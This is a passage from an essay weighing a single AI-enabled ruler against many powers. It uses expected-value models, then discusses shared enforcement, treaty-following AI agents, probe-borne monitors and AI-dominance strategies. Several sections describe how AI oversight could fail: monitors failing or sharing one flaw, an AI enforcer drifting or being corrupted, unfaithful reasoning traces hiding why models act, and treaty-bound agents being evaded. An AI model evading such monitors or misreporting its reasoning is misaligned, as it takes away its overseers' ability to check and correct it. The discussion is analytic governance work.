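MacAskill's estimate that a surviving future would be worth 5 to 10% of what it could be is an average over all the ways the future might go, including some in which one person rules, so it can't be used as the value of *m*. If the average is 7.5% and there is a 25% chance of a single controller, many powers might achieve 10% and a single controller nothing, or many powers 5% and a single controller 15%. The estimate should also already include the losses MacAskill expects from conflict, so subtracting *L* from it would count some losses twice.

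The estimate has also changed a lot. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill put it below 1% in his earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. The essay's arguments raised it to nearly 10%, and further analysis then lowered it slightly. An estimate that new arguments can move tenfold gives little support to any precise threshold.

The closest thing to a published estimate of *L* is 20%, which is how much a commenter expected to lose to settlers who only want to grow. The commenter was replying to *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. If *L* is 20%, one controller is better only if *s* is more than 80% of *m*, so someone who thinks a ruler's values would be worth half as much as everyone's together should still prefer many powers.

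The 20% estimate covers only one source of conflict, and is based on the assumptions that nobody tries to restrain these settlers and that whatever they take becomes worthless. Carlsmith is less sure of the second assumption, because the settlers would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and compete with one another, and minds like that might be conscious. If their galaxies were worth half as much as other people's, the loss would be 10%. But Carlsmith also thinks their world might contain a great deal of suffering, in which case the loss could be far more than 20%.

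Nobody has published an estimate of *L* as a whole, or of *L₁*, *x* or *c*. The value of *k* depends partly on a moral judgement and partly on how easily people could produce extreme suffering. Forethought's models give figures for *s* and *m*, but these figures depend on guesses about how many people have the right values.

### Harm that the controller does

The formula is too kind to the controller, because it counts harm only in a world of many powers. A ruler may also cause suffering, out of cruelty or because he doesn't care. Let *y* be the share of resources that a single controller would use harmfully, on average, and let *x* now include harm that the many powers do for reasons other than extortion. One controller is better if

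*k*(*x* − *y*) > *m*(1 − *L*) − *s*(1 − *L₁*) + *c*

When *k* is very large, the choice between one ruler and many depends almost entirely on whether *x* is greater than *y*. Giving heavy weight to suffering is therefore a reason to want whichever arrangement causes less of it, and not in itself a reason to want one ruler.

In the earlier example, 1% of people would enjoy filling galaxies with suffering, but the chance that a ruler was one of them was about one in six. Suppose such a person would use a tenth of his resources this way. With many randomly chosen power holders, cruelty takes up 0.1% of all resources. Under one ruler, it takes up 1.7% on average. If the many powers also use 1% of resources to carry out threats, their total is 1.1%, still less than under one ruler. With *k* at 10, harm subtracts 11 points under many powers and 17 under one ruler.

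Seth Herd (2026) is more optimistic in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence). If one person gains secure control of an obedient ASI, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the risk of a very bad one at 1 to 10%. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10% of attainable value, and a very bad ruler would use a tenth of all resources to do harm and the rest for nothing of value. If *k* is 10, the expected value is 8.9% at the low end of Herd's risk range and −1%, which is worse than extinction, at the high end.

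Herd also has a less demanding standard for a "good" future than MacAskill does. For Herd, it is roughly one that the people in it, and thoughtful people today, would approve of. On linear values, such a future could be worth far less than 10%, in which case even a 1% risk of a very bad ruler might outweigh it.

Like Davidson, Herd thinks a ruler with secure power would have less reason to mistreat people. Herd adds that past rulers did much of their damage because frightened subordinates gave them false information. One Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. An honest ASI would prevent such mistakes, and Herd expects that over decades or centuries a basically decent ruler would listen to criticism, think it over and improve.

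A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, a debate between Herd and a critic, doubts that the ruler would reconsider his values. People often examine their values because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler with every comfort might never do so. He might also ask the ASI to change him in some other way first, and lose interest in improving. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of seriously reconsidering his values and a 4% chance of making a change after which he never will. The chance that he ever reconsiders them is then only one in five, however long he lives.

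A ruler's indifference could do as much damage as cruelty. Herd raises the possibility that a basically good ruler never recognises that the welfare of conscious AIs matters. A minority who cared about digital minds could trade with other powers to get those minds treated better, as Forethought points out, but would have nothing to offer a single ruler.

Readers of Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about how badly an indifferent ruler would treat people. One argued that past conquerors were sometimes kind because they needed others, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if machines could easily have replaced anyone he liked. Another replied that, beyond physical comforts, people mostly want others to feel or behave in certain ways towards them. The first reader answered that a dictator could get what he wanted by making everyone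 afraid, or might find AIs equally satisfying company.

Herd mainly compares one ruler with a world in which most people have AI that could invent superweapons or build still more powerful AI, and does not claim that one ruler would be better than any division of power. Conflict loss in that world might be close to 100%, but we can infer little from this about ten states that can inspect one another's laboratories. Herd is also undecided about whether concentrating power would be better than spreading it if there were no serious risk of losing control of the AI itself.

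### When everything depends on one ruler

Outcomes vary more under one ruler than under many, because nobody else's choices can make up for that ruler's. If harm weighs more than good, this variation may count against having one ruler, depending on whether the extra weight applies to each harm separately or only to the net result.

Suppose anyone who controls galaxies has a 90% chance of doing as much good with them as possible and a 10% chance of doing as much harm as possible. Suppose also that harm counts ten times as much as good. If this weight applies to each harm separately, the expected value is −10% of the maximum (0.9 − 0.1 × 10), whether there is one ruler or ten equal powers.

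Suppose the extra weight applies only if the future as a whole contains more harm than good. The expected value under one ruler is still −10%. With ten powers that turn out good or bad independently, the bad ones outnumber the good in only about one case in 7,000, so the expected value is about 80%. The advantage of having ten powers would shrink if they all relied on the same AI adviser.

Sharing control among a few people can reduce the risk without creating a multipolar world. Herd suggests that a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. If each of three rulers has an independent 5% chance of having terrible values and two must agree on any decision, the chance that terrible values prevail is 0.7%. Friends who seized power together would probably be too alike for the risk to fall that far.

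Uncertainty about a ruler's values also matters when takeovers select for bad values. A comment on Forethought's essay points out that people know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of humans. Suppose human values average 5 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, while AI values average 6 with a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a bell curve. If only the worst tenth of each group would seize power, the humans who do so would average 3.2 and the AIs only 0.7, even though AIs have better values on average.

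### Inputs that change together

Combining separate averages of the inputs can give the wrong answer, because *m* is likely to be high when *L* is low, since trustworthy contracts and inspections help powers both trade and avoid war.

Suppose these arrangements are equally likely to work or fail. If they work, *m* is 50% and *L* is 10%, so the powers achieve 45%. If they fail, *m* is 2% and *L* is 90%, so they achieve 0.2%. The average is 22.6%. Someone who averaged the inputs first would get an *m* of 26% and an *L* of 50%, and conclude that the powers would achieve only 13%. A controller who could achieve 15% would then look better than many powers, even though the powers would achieve more on average.

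Extortion can lower *m* even if no threat is carried out and nothing is wasted or destroyed. In an earlier example, extorters took three quarters of what people with the right values owned, which lowered the value of the future from 10% to 2.5%. If one person in ten has the right values, a ruler chosen by lottery would still achieve 10% on average, four times as much. But if people with the right values were only a quarter as likely as others to seize power, the ruler would achieve 2.7% on average, barely better than 2.5%.

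Preventing conflict can also reduce *s*. Carlsmith warns that controlling competition from above may lead to stagnation, incompetence and a uniform culture, as well as outright tyranny. For example, a ruler who forbids all independent settlements might lose nothing to rebellion but achieve only 1%. One who allows them might achieve 5% before conflict and lose a fifth of that to rebellions, leaving 4%, four times what the first ruler achieves.

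### Values with a ceiling

On views that put a low ceiling on value, wasting resources hardly matters, because many powers could burn nine tenths of all galaxies in a race and still have far more than they needed to reach the ceiling. In an example from MacAskill, a pleasant common-sense utopia in one solar system achieves 80% of attainable value on such a view, but only 0.01% on a view without a ceiling. How much would be lost under a ruler who wanted nothing more ambitious therefore depends on which view is right.

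Harm may matter much more. If a view limits the value of goods and bads separately and treats them alike, MacAskill calculates that devoting just one part in 10²² of all resources to something bad would keep the future below half of its attainable value. That is about one star system's worth of resources in the whole reachable universe. Neither one ruler nor many powers could easily keep harmful uses below that level. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the better arrangement is again the one that causes less harm.

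If a view instead adds goods and bads together before applying the ceiling, it strongly favours many powers. In MacAskill's example, the best future on one such view is worth 1 and the worst −10,000. Rule by someone who would otherwise provide the common-sense utopia then has negative expected value if the chance that he would create the worst future exceeds 1 in 12,500. Many powers would be much safer, because the good most of them did would cancel the harm a few did. MacAskill doubts this kind of view partly because it implies that a tiny change in the balance of good and bad can turn a terrible future into an excellent one.

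Some views with ceilings also value variety. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes a newer proposal by MacAskill in which each further life of the same kind adds less value. Suppose there are a thousand equally valuable kinds of life. A ruler who creates only ten of them achieves 1% of the possible value, however many galaxies he owns. A hundred powers who each choose ten kinds at random would together create about 63% of the kinds, using only a small part of their resources, so even a very wasteful war would be a weak reason to prefer one ruler.

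Someone who is unsure which view is right also needs a method for comparing the views, and the choice of method can reverse the answer. MacAskill compares a cautious option with a gamble. The cautious option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The gamble has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If all views count the difference between extinction and the best future as equally important, the cautious option is far better. If they instead have equal variance across possible outcomes, it is only slightly better. A third method, based on judgements that pairs of views share, strongly favours the gamble. A choice between a dependable group of powers and one ruler who might be wonderful or terrible could also depend on the method used.

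### Which inputs decide the answer

The table shows how far each input would have to change, by itself, to reverse the result in two examples on linear values. Both start with *s* at 1%, *m* at 10%, *L* at 20% and *k* at 10, and assume that one controller does no harm and loses nothing to conflict or the transition. In the first example, nobody does harm, so many powers are ahead by 8% to 1%. In the second, many powers use 1% of resources to carry out threats, so one controller is ahead by 1% to −2%.

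| Input | Many powers ahead, 8% to 1% | One controller ahead, 1% to −2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *L*, waste among many powers | Must rise above 90% | Cannot reverse the result |
| *x*, harm by many powers | Must rise above 0.7% | Must fall below 0.7% |
| *k*, weight of harm | Cannot reverse the result | Must fall below 7 |
| *s*, value under one controller | Must rise above 8% | Cannot reverse the result |
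| *m*, value under many powers | Must fall below 1.25% | Must rise above 13.75% |
| *y*, harm by one controller | Cannot reverse the result | Must rise above 0.3% |
| *c*, cost of the transition | Cannot reverse the result | Must rise above 3 points |
| *L₁*, waste under one controller | Cannot reverse the result | Cannot reverse the result |

In the second example, many powers that kept carrying out threats would not do better than a single controller, even if they never went to war. But a 3% chance that the controller would use a tenth of all resources to cause suffering would be enough to erase the controller's advantage.

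## Common enforcement without a single ruler

In one of the earlier examples, a single controller achieved 1% of attainable value, while many powers produced a future worth −2%. Without executed threats, the many powers would have achieved 8%. Suppose the same powers keep their galaxies but set up a common body to prevent threats. They would do better than the controller even if this body prevented only a third of the harm from threats and did nothing about war or arming. If it prevented nine tenths of that harm and half of the waste, and used 1% of all resources to do so, they would achieve 7.9%.

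The argument from threats and wars may therefore not justify a single controller. It gives a reason to want common enforcement, but not to replace everyone's values with one person's. An enforcement body that could defeat any challenge would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The disagreement is about whether such a body could exist and keep to its task without becoming a single controller.

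### The powers an enforcer needs

| What the enforcer must be able to do | What it can leave to the parties |
| --- | --- |
| Find prohibited weapons, dangerous laboratories and unauthorised launches | What else they build, and what they do with their galaxies |
| Cancel commitments to extort, disable the machines that would carry them out, and return what the extorter gained | What they trade, and on what terms |
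| Repel attacks and punish attackers | How they govern themselves |

The enforcer would also need a court to decide disputed cases and enough tax revenue to pay for its work. These powers don't have to belong to one organisation. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which explains a proposed treaty on AI, points out that separate treaties set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced the largest arsenals. The agency, which has no army, inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council.

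An enforcer with such a narrow task would stop Alice from threatening to mistreat animals, but not from mistreating them because she enjoys it. On views that give heavy weight to bad outcomes, such mistreatment could matter more than all the wars the enforcer prevents.

### Federations and unions

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that all people who can affect one another must live under some civil constitution. A neighbour subject to no law endangers me even if he does nothing, so I may require him either to accept a common law or to move away. Kant thought reason required states to accept a common law too, but that they would refuse, and he worried that a world government might become a despotism. He therefore proposed a voluntary federation of republics, which would give up war but keep their independence. The federation would gradually attract new members.

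A federation that cannot coerce its members does little to solve commitment problems. In the earlier example of preventive war, it could not have made A, the growing power, keep a promise to pay B.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for an arrangement stronger than a league and weaker than a state. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argues that people need protection from despotism at home as well as from war. He says the usual choice between anarchy and hierarchy leaves out a third option, *negarchy*, in which the members of a union restrain one another. His example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias and had equal votes in the Senate. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney applies the idea to the whole world, arguing that technology has enlarged the area within which people need this kind of protection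 and that a mutually restraining world government is now necessary.

The American union kept the peace among its members for 72 years and then broke down in a civil war that killed around 700,000 people, about 2% of the population. One cause was that the members had never agreed on who held final authority. John C. Calhoun held that the people of each state remained sovereign, while Daniel Webster held that sovereignty lay with a national majority. Expansion worsened the dispute, because each new state could tip the balance between the slave states and the free ones. Settling space would raise this problem on a far larger scale. If votes depended on how many galaxies a power held, the fastest settlers would gain control of the enforcer, so the members would have to fix their shares before anyone left.

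The union also held together for so long partly by leaving slavery alone. The peace among the states did not help the roughly four million people held as slaves in the southern states by 1860.

Even so, the Civil War is weak evidence for a single ruler. It strengthened the federal government, but the country kept its elections, courts and states. The historian James McPherson notes that Americans used to treat "the United States" as a plural noun but made it singular after 1865. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes the alliance of industrial democracies after the Second World War as a second version of the American system. The alliance's members haven't fought a major war against one another, though American power may be part of the reason.

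### A code that enforces itself

The powers might not need a common government. Bostrom's moral code would spread because its followers favour one another, which gives others a reason to join. Suppose a power loses 10 by following the code, because it must admit inspectors and give up extortion, but gains 3 from its dealings with each other follower. Once four powers follow the code, a fifth would gain 12 and lose 10 by joining, and later ones would gain more. The first four would join only if they expected more powers to join later.

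Exclusion is a weak punishment for a power that has little to gain from trade. Powers with linear values that want the same galaxies for different ends are often in this position, and settlers who care only about growth always are. The code's followers would therefore need force as well. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) considers a limit on how much any civilisation may own, low enough that none could start a galaxy-wide disaster. If one went over the limit, several others would combine to contain it, which would also stop it from dominating them. But a few civilisations might decide that the limit was foolish and pool their resources. Stone expects this to happen often among billions of civilisations.

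*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* suggests something similar for states developing AI. They would declare in advance what would make them intervene, and use these declarations to shift opinion in other states towards cooperation. Clear thresholds leave less room for bluffing, but each state must still convince the others that it would act.

### Treaties that AI agents carry out

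A treaty is worth little if the agents who act for a state can break it. *Law-Following AI 3* makes this point about future agreements on space colonisation and the welfare of digital minds. If one side cannot show that its AI agents will comply, the other has little reason to sign.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their own state except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply and consider their plausible readings and any rulings by the treaty's court. It would then estimate the chance that the action was a breach, and refuse if that chance was too high.

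States could then check that each other's agents follow the treaty without watching everything the agents do, which would expose military secrets. A leading state could also credibly promise to share the benefits of AI later, when nobody else would be strong enough to make it do so.

AI models already argue about international law quite well. In a 2025 student competition, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks without knowing that AI had written them, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. A more serious problem is that a model's account of its reasoning may be false. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law but did not use that method to reach their answers. An inspector who reads an agent's reasoning may therefore not learn why it acted.

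States could also evade such a treaty. One agent might build a power station, another a large mirror and a third a guidance system, without any of them concluding that it was helping to make a laser weapon. A state could run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, or replace a compliant model with one that ignored the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi also doubt that states would use agents that ignored the states' interests when a provision had several defensible readings. They suggest a special court that would rule on hypothetical cases in advance, which would leave less to the agents' judgement.

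### Monitors that travel with settlers

Courts and armies on Earth could do little about a crime in another galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* concludes that enforcement would have to be spread throughout the inhabited universe and prevent violations, because nobody could punish them afterwards. It discusses a suggestion from a supplement to *AI 2040* that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to stop the new colony from seizing others' resources. The essay adds that taxation might be the best way to pay for goods such as defence against aliens, but this would give the enforcers a wider task than keeping the peace.

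Stone reports a milder proposal by Jacob Watts, in which the monitors have little power of their own. They would instantly delete anything irrelevant they saw and alert others to anything dangerous. This could work within a solar system, where help is near. In another galaxy, help could be millions of years away, so the monitors would themselves need a way to stop the settlers.

If one monitor went to each of 20 billion galaxies, and each monitor had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failing, about 20 galaxies would escape control. That would hardly matter if their neighbours could defend themselves, but if settlers could trigger vacuum decay, a single failure could destroy everything within reach. If all the monitors ran the same software, one flaw could disable them all. Ten powers could reduce this danger by each designing a monitor and putting all ten on every probe.

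The powers would have to agree on all this before the first launch, and existing space law gives them little to build on. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, argue that the Cold War-era institutions for governing space no longer work.

### Would the powers agree?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows one difficulty. Each began with ten galaxies, and Alice's threat to mistreat animals won her two of Bob's. A ban on threats would deprive her of those two, so she would want two galaxies in return for agreeing to it. If Bob gave them to her, the ban would save him only from the risk that she would carry out the threat.

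Alice would be more willing to sign before she knew whether she would be making threats or receiving them. It might also help to bargain before people become rich enough to want ever more galaxies, as Forethought points out. But states have tended to set up common institutions only after a disaster. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, and both followed world wars.

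The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. An enforcer that promises to punish attackers is making a threat, because it commits to a punishment it would not otherwise want to carry out. Powers that tell a reluctant neighbour to join their union or face attack are also making a threat, one that Kant's argument about neighbours might seem to allow. A workable treaty would therefore have to record who owns what and prohibit only commitments to harm others in order to get more.

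Alice could still claim that she mistreats animals for pleasure, and that Bob is merely paying her to stop. Judges would not have to determine her motives if the treaty banned the mistreatment itself. But Alice would then give up some of her freedom at home, and might ask Bob to give up something in return. Bans are most promising for acts that many parties hate and few want for their own sake. Extreme cruelty probably qualifies, but parties that disagree about which beings can suffer will disagree about what is cruel.

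### Could the enforcer take everything?

An enforcer with enough power to stop everyone might also be able to rob them. John Locke, whom Deudney quotes, thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men.

The danger that the enforcer will seize power is real, but it is a weak reason to choose a single controller from the start. In the example at the beginning of this section, common enforcement achieves 7.9% and a single controller 1%. If the enforcer seized power and ruled as well as that controller, common enforcement would still be the better choice, however likely the seizure was. If the enforcer ruled so badly that the future was worth −10%, common enforcement would be better as long as the chance of a seizure was below about 39%.

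An enforcer also doesn't need to be stronger than all the members together. If there were ten equal powers, an enforcer as strong as two of them could defeat any single violator but would lose to the members if they united against it. This works only if no member is too strong. If one power had more than half of all military strength, an enforcer able to restrain it could also defeat the other nine combined.

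Defense dominance would protect both members and violators from the enforcer. If conquering a galaxy took 100 times as many resources as defending it, the enforcer could neither steal galaxies easily nor punish a power that had fortified its own. The enforcer would have to rely on inspections and monitors that the powers had accepted before they spread out.

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, argues that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power, which requires dividing power. Suppose the enforcer can use force only if seven of the ten powers agree. If each has an independent 5% chance of supporting a takeover, the chance that at least seven do is about one in 12 million. But the same rule makes it harder to punish violators. If each of the other nine powers has a 20% chance of protecting a violator, the vote to punish it fails about 26% of the time. Even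 then, violators would lose on average if punishment meant returning their gains and giving up a little over a third as much again.

Divided control can also be too slow in an emergency. The Americans who wrote the Constitution considered having two chief executives, as the Roman Republic did, but remembered that Rome had lost an army at Cannae under a divided command. They gave one president command of the armed forces and left it to Congress to declare war and provide the money.

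A narrow mandate helps if the enforcer cannot widen it. *America's Relation to World Order* (2018) describes the United States government as a limited sovereign that cannot set the boundaries of its own authority, which is why American courts are so powerful. An AI enforcer might keep to its limits better than officials do. Bostrom points out that it need not share the tendency of human bureaucracies to expand their powers. But Stone warns that its values could drift, someone could corrupt it, or it could start a galaxy-wide disaster itself. The members would therefore need to inspect its code, test copies and keep the ability to shut it down. If only one member understood how it worked, that member might become the real ruler.

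A stable arrangement between rivalry and rule by one person therefore seems possible if the powers are similar in strength, can inspect one another's AIs, and reach agreement before they settle space. Nobody has shown that it could last for millions of years. It is also much less likely if one power is already far ahead, because that power would have little reason to submit to an enforcer and the others could not force it to.

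## Peace as a reason for seeking dominance

A power that is far ahead of the others may try to rule them instead of submitting to a common enforcer, and may argue that this would make everyone safer. This old argument depends on three claims, that dominance would bring peace, that this particular power should hold it, and that it could win dominance with little loss. The last claim corresponds to the fourth premise of the case for a single controller, because a struggle for control could cause the losses that a single controller would avoid.

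### Rome and the Caledonians

The historian Tacitus wrote speeches for both sides of the argument. In his *Histories*, the Roman general Cerialis addresses two Gallic tribes that had joined a revolt in AD 70. He tells them that Gaul always had petty kings and wars until it accepted Roman law. He argues that peace requires armies, armies require pay, and pay requires taxes, so the tribes are only paying for their own protection. If Rome fell, he warns, every nation would fight every other, and the Gauls would be in the most danger because they had the most gold.

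This is a reasonable case for keeping an existing empire. But when Cerialis explains how the empire began, he claims that the Romans came to Gaul because the Gauls invited them, and he leaves out the enormous death toll of Caesar's war.

In *Agricola*, Tacitus attributes the reply to Calgacus, who led the Caledonians of northern Britain against Rome in about AD 83. He says the Romans plunder rich enemies out of greed and poor ones out of ambition, that submitting to them brings no safety, and that they "make a desolation and call it peace." Tacitus reports that 10,000 Caledonians and 360 Romans died in the battle that followed. He probably invented the speech, and the figures are doubtful, but Calgacus has a point, because people killed in a conquest don't benefit from the peace that follows.

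### Dante's ruler with nothing left to covet

In *Monarchy*, written in the 1310s, the poet Dante argued that humanity could fulfil its potential only in peace, and that peace required one ruler above all others. He reasoned that if two princes quarrel and neither is subject to the other, someone else has to judge between them. If that judge is a third prince, he might have quarrels of his own that need judging, so there must finally be a judge who has no equals.

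Dante also thought that this ruler would be just. He considered greed the main enemy of justice, and a ruler whose territory ended only at the ocean would have nothing left to covet, but the king of Castile could covet Aragon because his own territory ended at its border.

The argument about judges supports a common court, and Dante's monarch is close to one. He would make only the rules that all people need in common, and leave kingdoms and cities to make laws that suited their own conditions. The argument about greed is weaker, because a ruler with no land left to conquer can still covet what his subjects own. A ruler with linear values would want every galaxy that his subjects were using for purposes other than his.

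Dante believed that Rome had a right to rule the world, partly because it had defeated every competitor and he took victory as God's verdict. By that standard, whoever wins deserves to rule. Henry VII, the emperor in Dante's day, entered Italy in 1310 promising to reconcile its warring factions. Several cities resisted, Dante urged him to attack Florence, and Henry's troops had to fight in the streets of Rome before his coronation. Henry died in 1313 with Italy still at war.

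### Russell and the atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his opposition to the First World War, saw this as a brief chance to create a world government. He expected that once the Soviet Union had the bomb too, the two sides would sooner or later fight a war that might end civilisation. In 1946 he proposed that the United States and its allies form a federation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it refused, he thought they should pressure it, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure it would then give in.

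Russell acknowledged that a war would do great harm if the threat failed. In a private letter of May 1948, he predicted that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe, that the United States would have to bomb Western Europe first, and that most educated people there would die in labour camps. "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while."

Suppose an early war would have destroyed a tenth of everything at stake, and a later one all of it. Starting the early war would have made sense only if it reduced the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. Russell thought the later war was almost certain, and if so, nearly any early war looks worthwhile. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the two sides never fought the war he expected. That shows he was too confident, though it doesn't prove he misjudged the danger, since avoiding war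 may have been luck. He may also have overrated the American lead, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. By the late 1950s he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

### Keeping a lead without a war

In March 1992 the *New York Times* published parts of a draft of the Pentagon's *Defense Planning Guidance*. The draft's first objective was to prevent a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union from emerging. Written under Paul Wolfowitz, it called for persuading other advanced countries that they didn't need a larger military role to protect their interests. The United States would take those interests into account, defend its allies, and stay strong enough to discourage anyone from challenging it. If it withdrew, countries such as Japan might arm themselves, and their neighbours might respond.

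The draft caused an outcry, and the Pentagon rewrote it in softer language. Of the historical proposals, this one arguably required the least effort, because the United States was already ahead and most of the countries it hoped to reassure were its allies. But reassurance did not stop China from becoming a rival, and using force to stop it could have started the kind of war the policy's supporters wanted to avoid. Scholars also disagree about whether American dominance kept the peace while it lasted.

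### A decisive lead in AI

Like Russell, today's advocates of dominance through AI begin with a technical lead that may not last. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips away from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick"). It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the "carrot"). He hoped that the coalition could turn its lead into a "durable advantage".

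Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. In a commentary on extracts from the essay, North (2025) objects that the programme left the nuclear stand-off in place, and that hostile states could do a lot of damage even with inferior AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military case in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He adds that the leader in AI might even be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

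Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would also make AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend six months on extra safety work, while a country two months ahead would not dare to slow down. He doubts that a treaty between equals would hold. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could come to dominate the other.

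By 2026 the proposals were more detailed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter export controls that would put American AI 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. It argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety testing, and that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the American lead were large. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims carefully. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei adds that the coalition's members would remain sovereign and that ideally the whole world would eventually join. The result would then be closer to a federation than to a single controller.

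An executive order of January 2025 made it official American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity and national security, without mentioning peace. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead at a congressional hearing in June 2026. In Washington that September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about safeguards while their countries competed for supremacy in AI, according to *AI arms race takes centre stage* (Ghobrial, 2026). *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS, 2026) describes a dialogue with China and a voluntary safety accord with large technology companies, but also a growing dependence on those companies to assess and control powerful AI. If a government wins dominance with systems it can't check for itself,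 a company may have the real control.

### Who should hold the lead?

Chinese dominance would end arms races as well as American dominance would, so the advocates need a separate reason to prefer democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warns that even if several AI powers were too evenly matched to conquer one another, each might permanently repress its own people. That risk would give him a reason to want democracies in the lead even if war were unlikely.

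*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a *Current Affairs* article, objects that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, and that someone worried about war should ask instead which countries are aggressive abroad. It accuses the current American government of such aggression. This is a fair objection to using autocracy as a measure of the danger of war. But if one country came to rule everyone permanently, the way it treated its own people would matter to the whole world.

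Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts competition and the correction of errors. That is an argument for dividing power among many people or groups. It supports American dominance only if power within the United States stays divided after it wins. But he warns that robot soldiers could free a dictator from any risk of a coup or popular revolt; the same robots would make an American president just as safe. Amodei lists democracies and AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and fears there will be too few "fingers on the button".

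### Would rivals wait to lose?

Suppose two powers have 50 units of resources each, but one leads in AI and will soon be able to take whatever it likes. The rival expects to keep 10 units. Sabotaging the leader's AI would use up 5 of the rival's units and have a 40% chance of restoring the balance. This would leave the rival with 21 units on average (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 − 5), so it acts. It would hold back only if it could count on keeping more than 37.5 units after losing the race. This is the problem of preventive war, except that the loser never gets another chance.

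A leader already too far ahead to stop would face less danger. If sabotage had only a 10% chance of success, the rival would do better to accept its 10 units. But the leader has to pass through the earlier stage first, unless it can hide its progress. Aschenbrenner accepts this in a footnote to *The free world must prevail*, writing that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's AI computers before the enemy gained an irreversible advantage.

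He would solve this by offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. In exchange for accepting rules on safety and weapons, China would receive a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. This offer would do most to prevent sabotage if it came while sabotage could still work, but he would wait until the outcome was clear. By then China would have no way to make the United States keep its word, unless the two had already set up something like the treaty-following AI agents that legal scholars have proposed.

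Amodei's offer to autocracies has a different weakness. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require members of the coalition to reject AI-powered repression, which might be very good for the people of an autocracy but bad for its rulers, who would decide whether to attack. Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, which is hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere.

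Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. If rivals believed this, they would have less reason for a desperate attack. But the leader would then have to stay ahead indefinitely, and its dominance would be less likely to end the arms race. Anthropic says Chinese companies have so far responded to the American lead by trying to catch up, using smuggled chips and copying the abilities of American models. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Smuggling and copying are much less destructive than sabotage, but they are also what one would expect from rivals who still think they can catch up.

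A race might also end with no human winner. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark calls the coalition strategy a delusion and argues that if the United States and China race to build AGI, "the only winners will be machines". A large lead would leave more time to make the AI controllable, but trying to gain one could make the rival hurry too.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some analysts expect the danger of sabotage to deter anyone from seeking dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state will feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate to everyone else. They argue that other states will therefore disable the project before it gets that far, and since each state knows this, none will try. They call this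 *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would lead to extreme escalation.

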